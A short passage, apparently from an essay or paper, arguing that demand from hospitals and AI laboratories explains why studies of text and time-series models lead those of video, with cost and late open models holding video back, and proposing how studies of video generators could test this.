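The evidence suggests that demand best explains why text and time series lead. That demand came from hospitals for time series and, more recently, from AI laboratories for text. Cost and the late arrival of good open models better explain why video fell behind. The gap is real, but the undercount made it look several times larger than it was.

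Video generators could help show which of these reasons matters most. Companies have an obvious interest in them, but they are expensive to run and harder to analyse than encoders. If demand is the main reason, detailed studies of generators should appear soon despite the difficulty. If such studies remain rare even for generators with public weights, cost and technical difficulty would be the better explanation.
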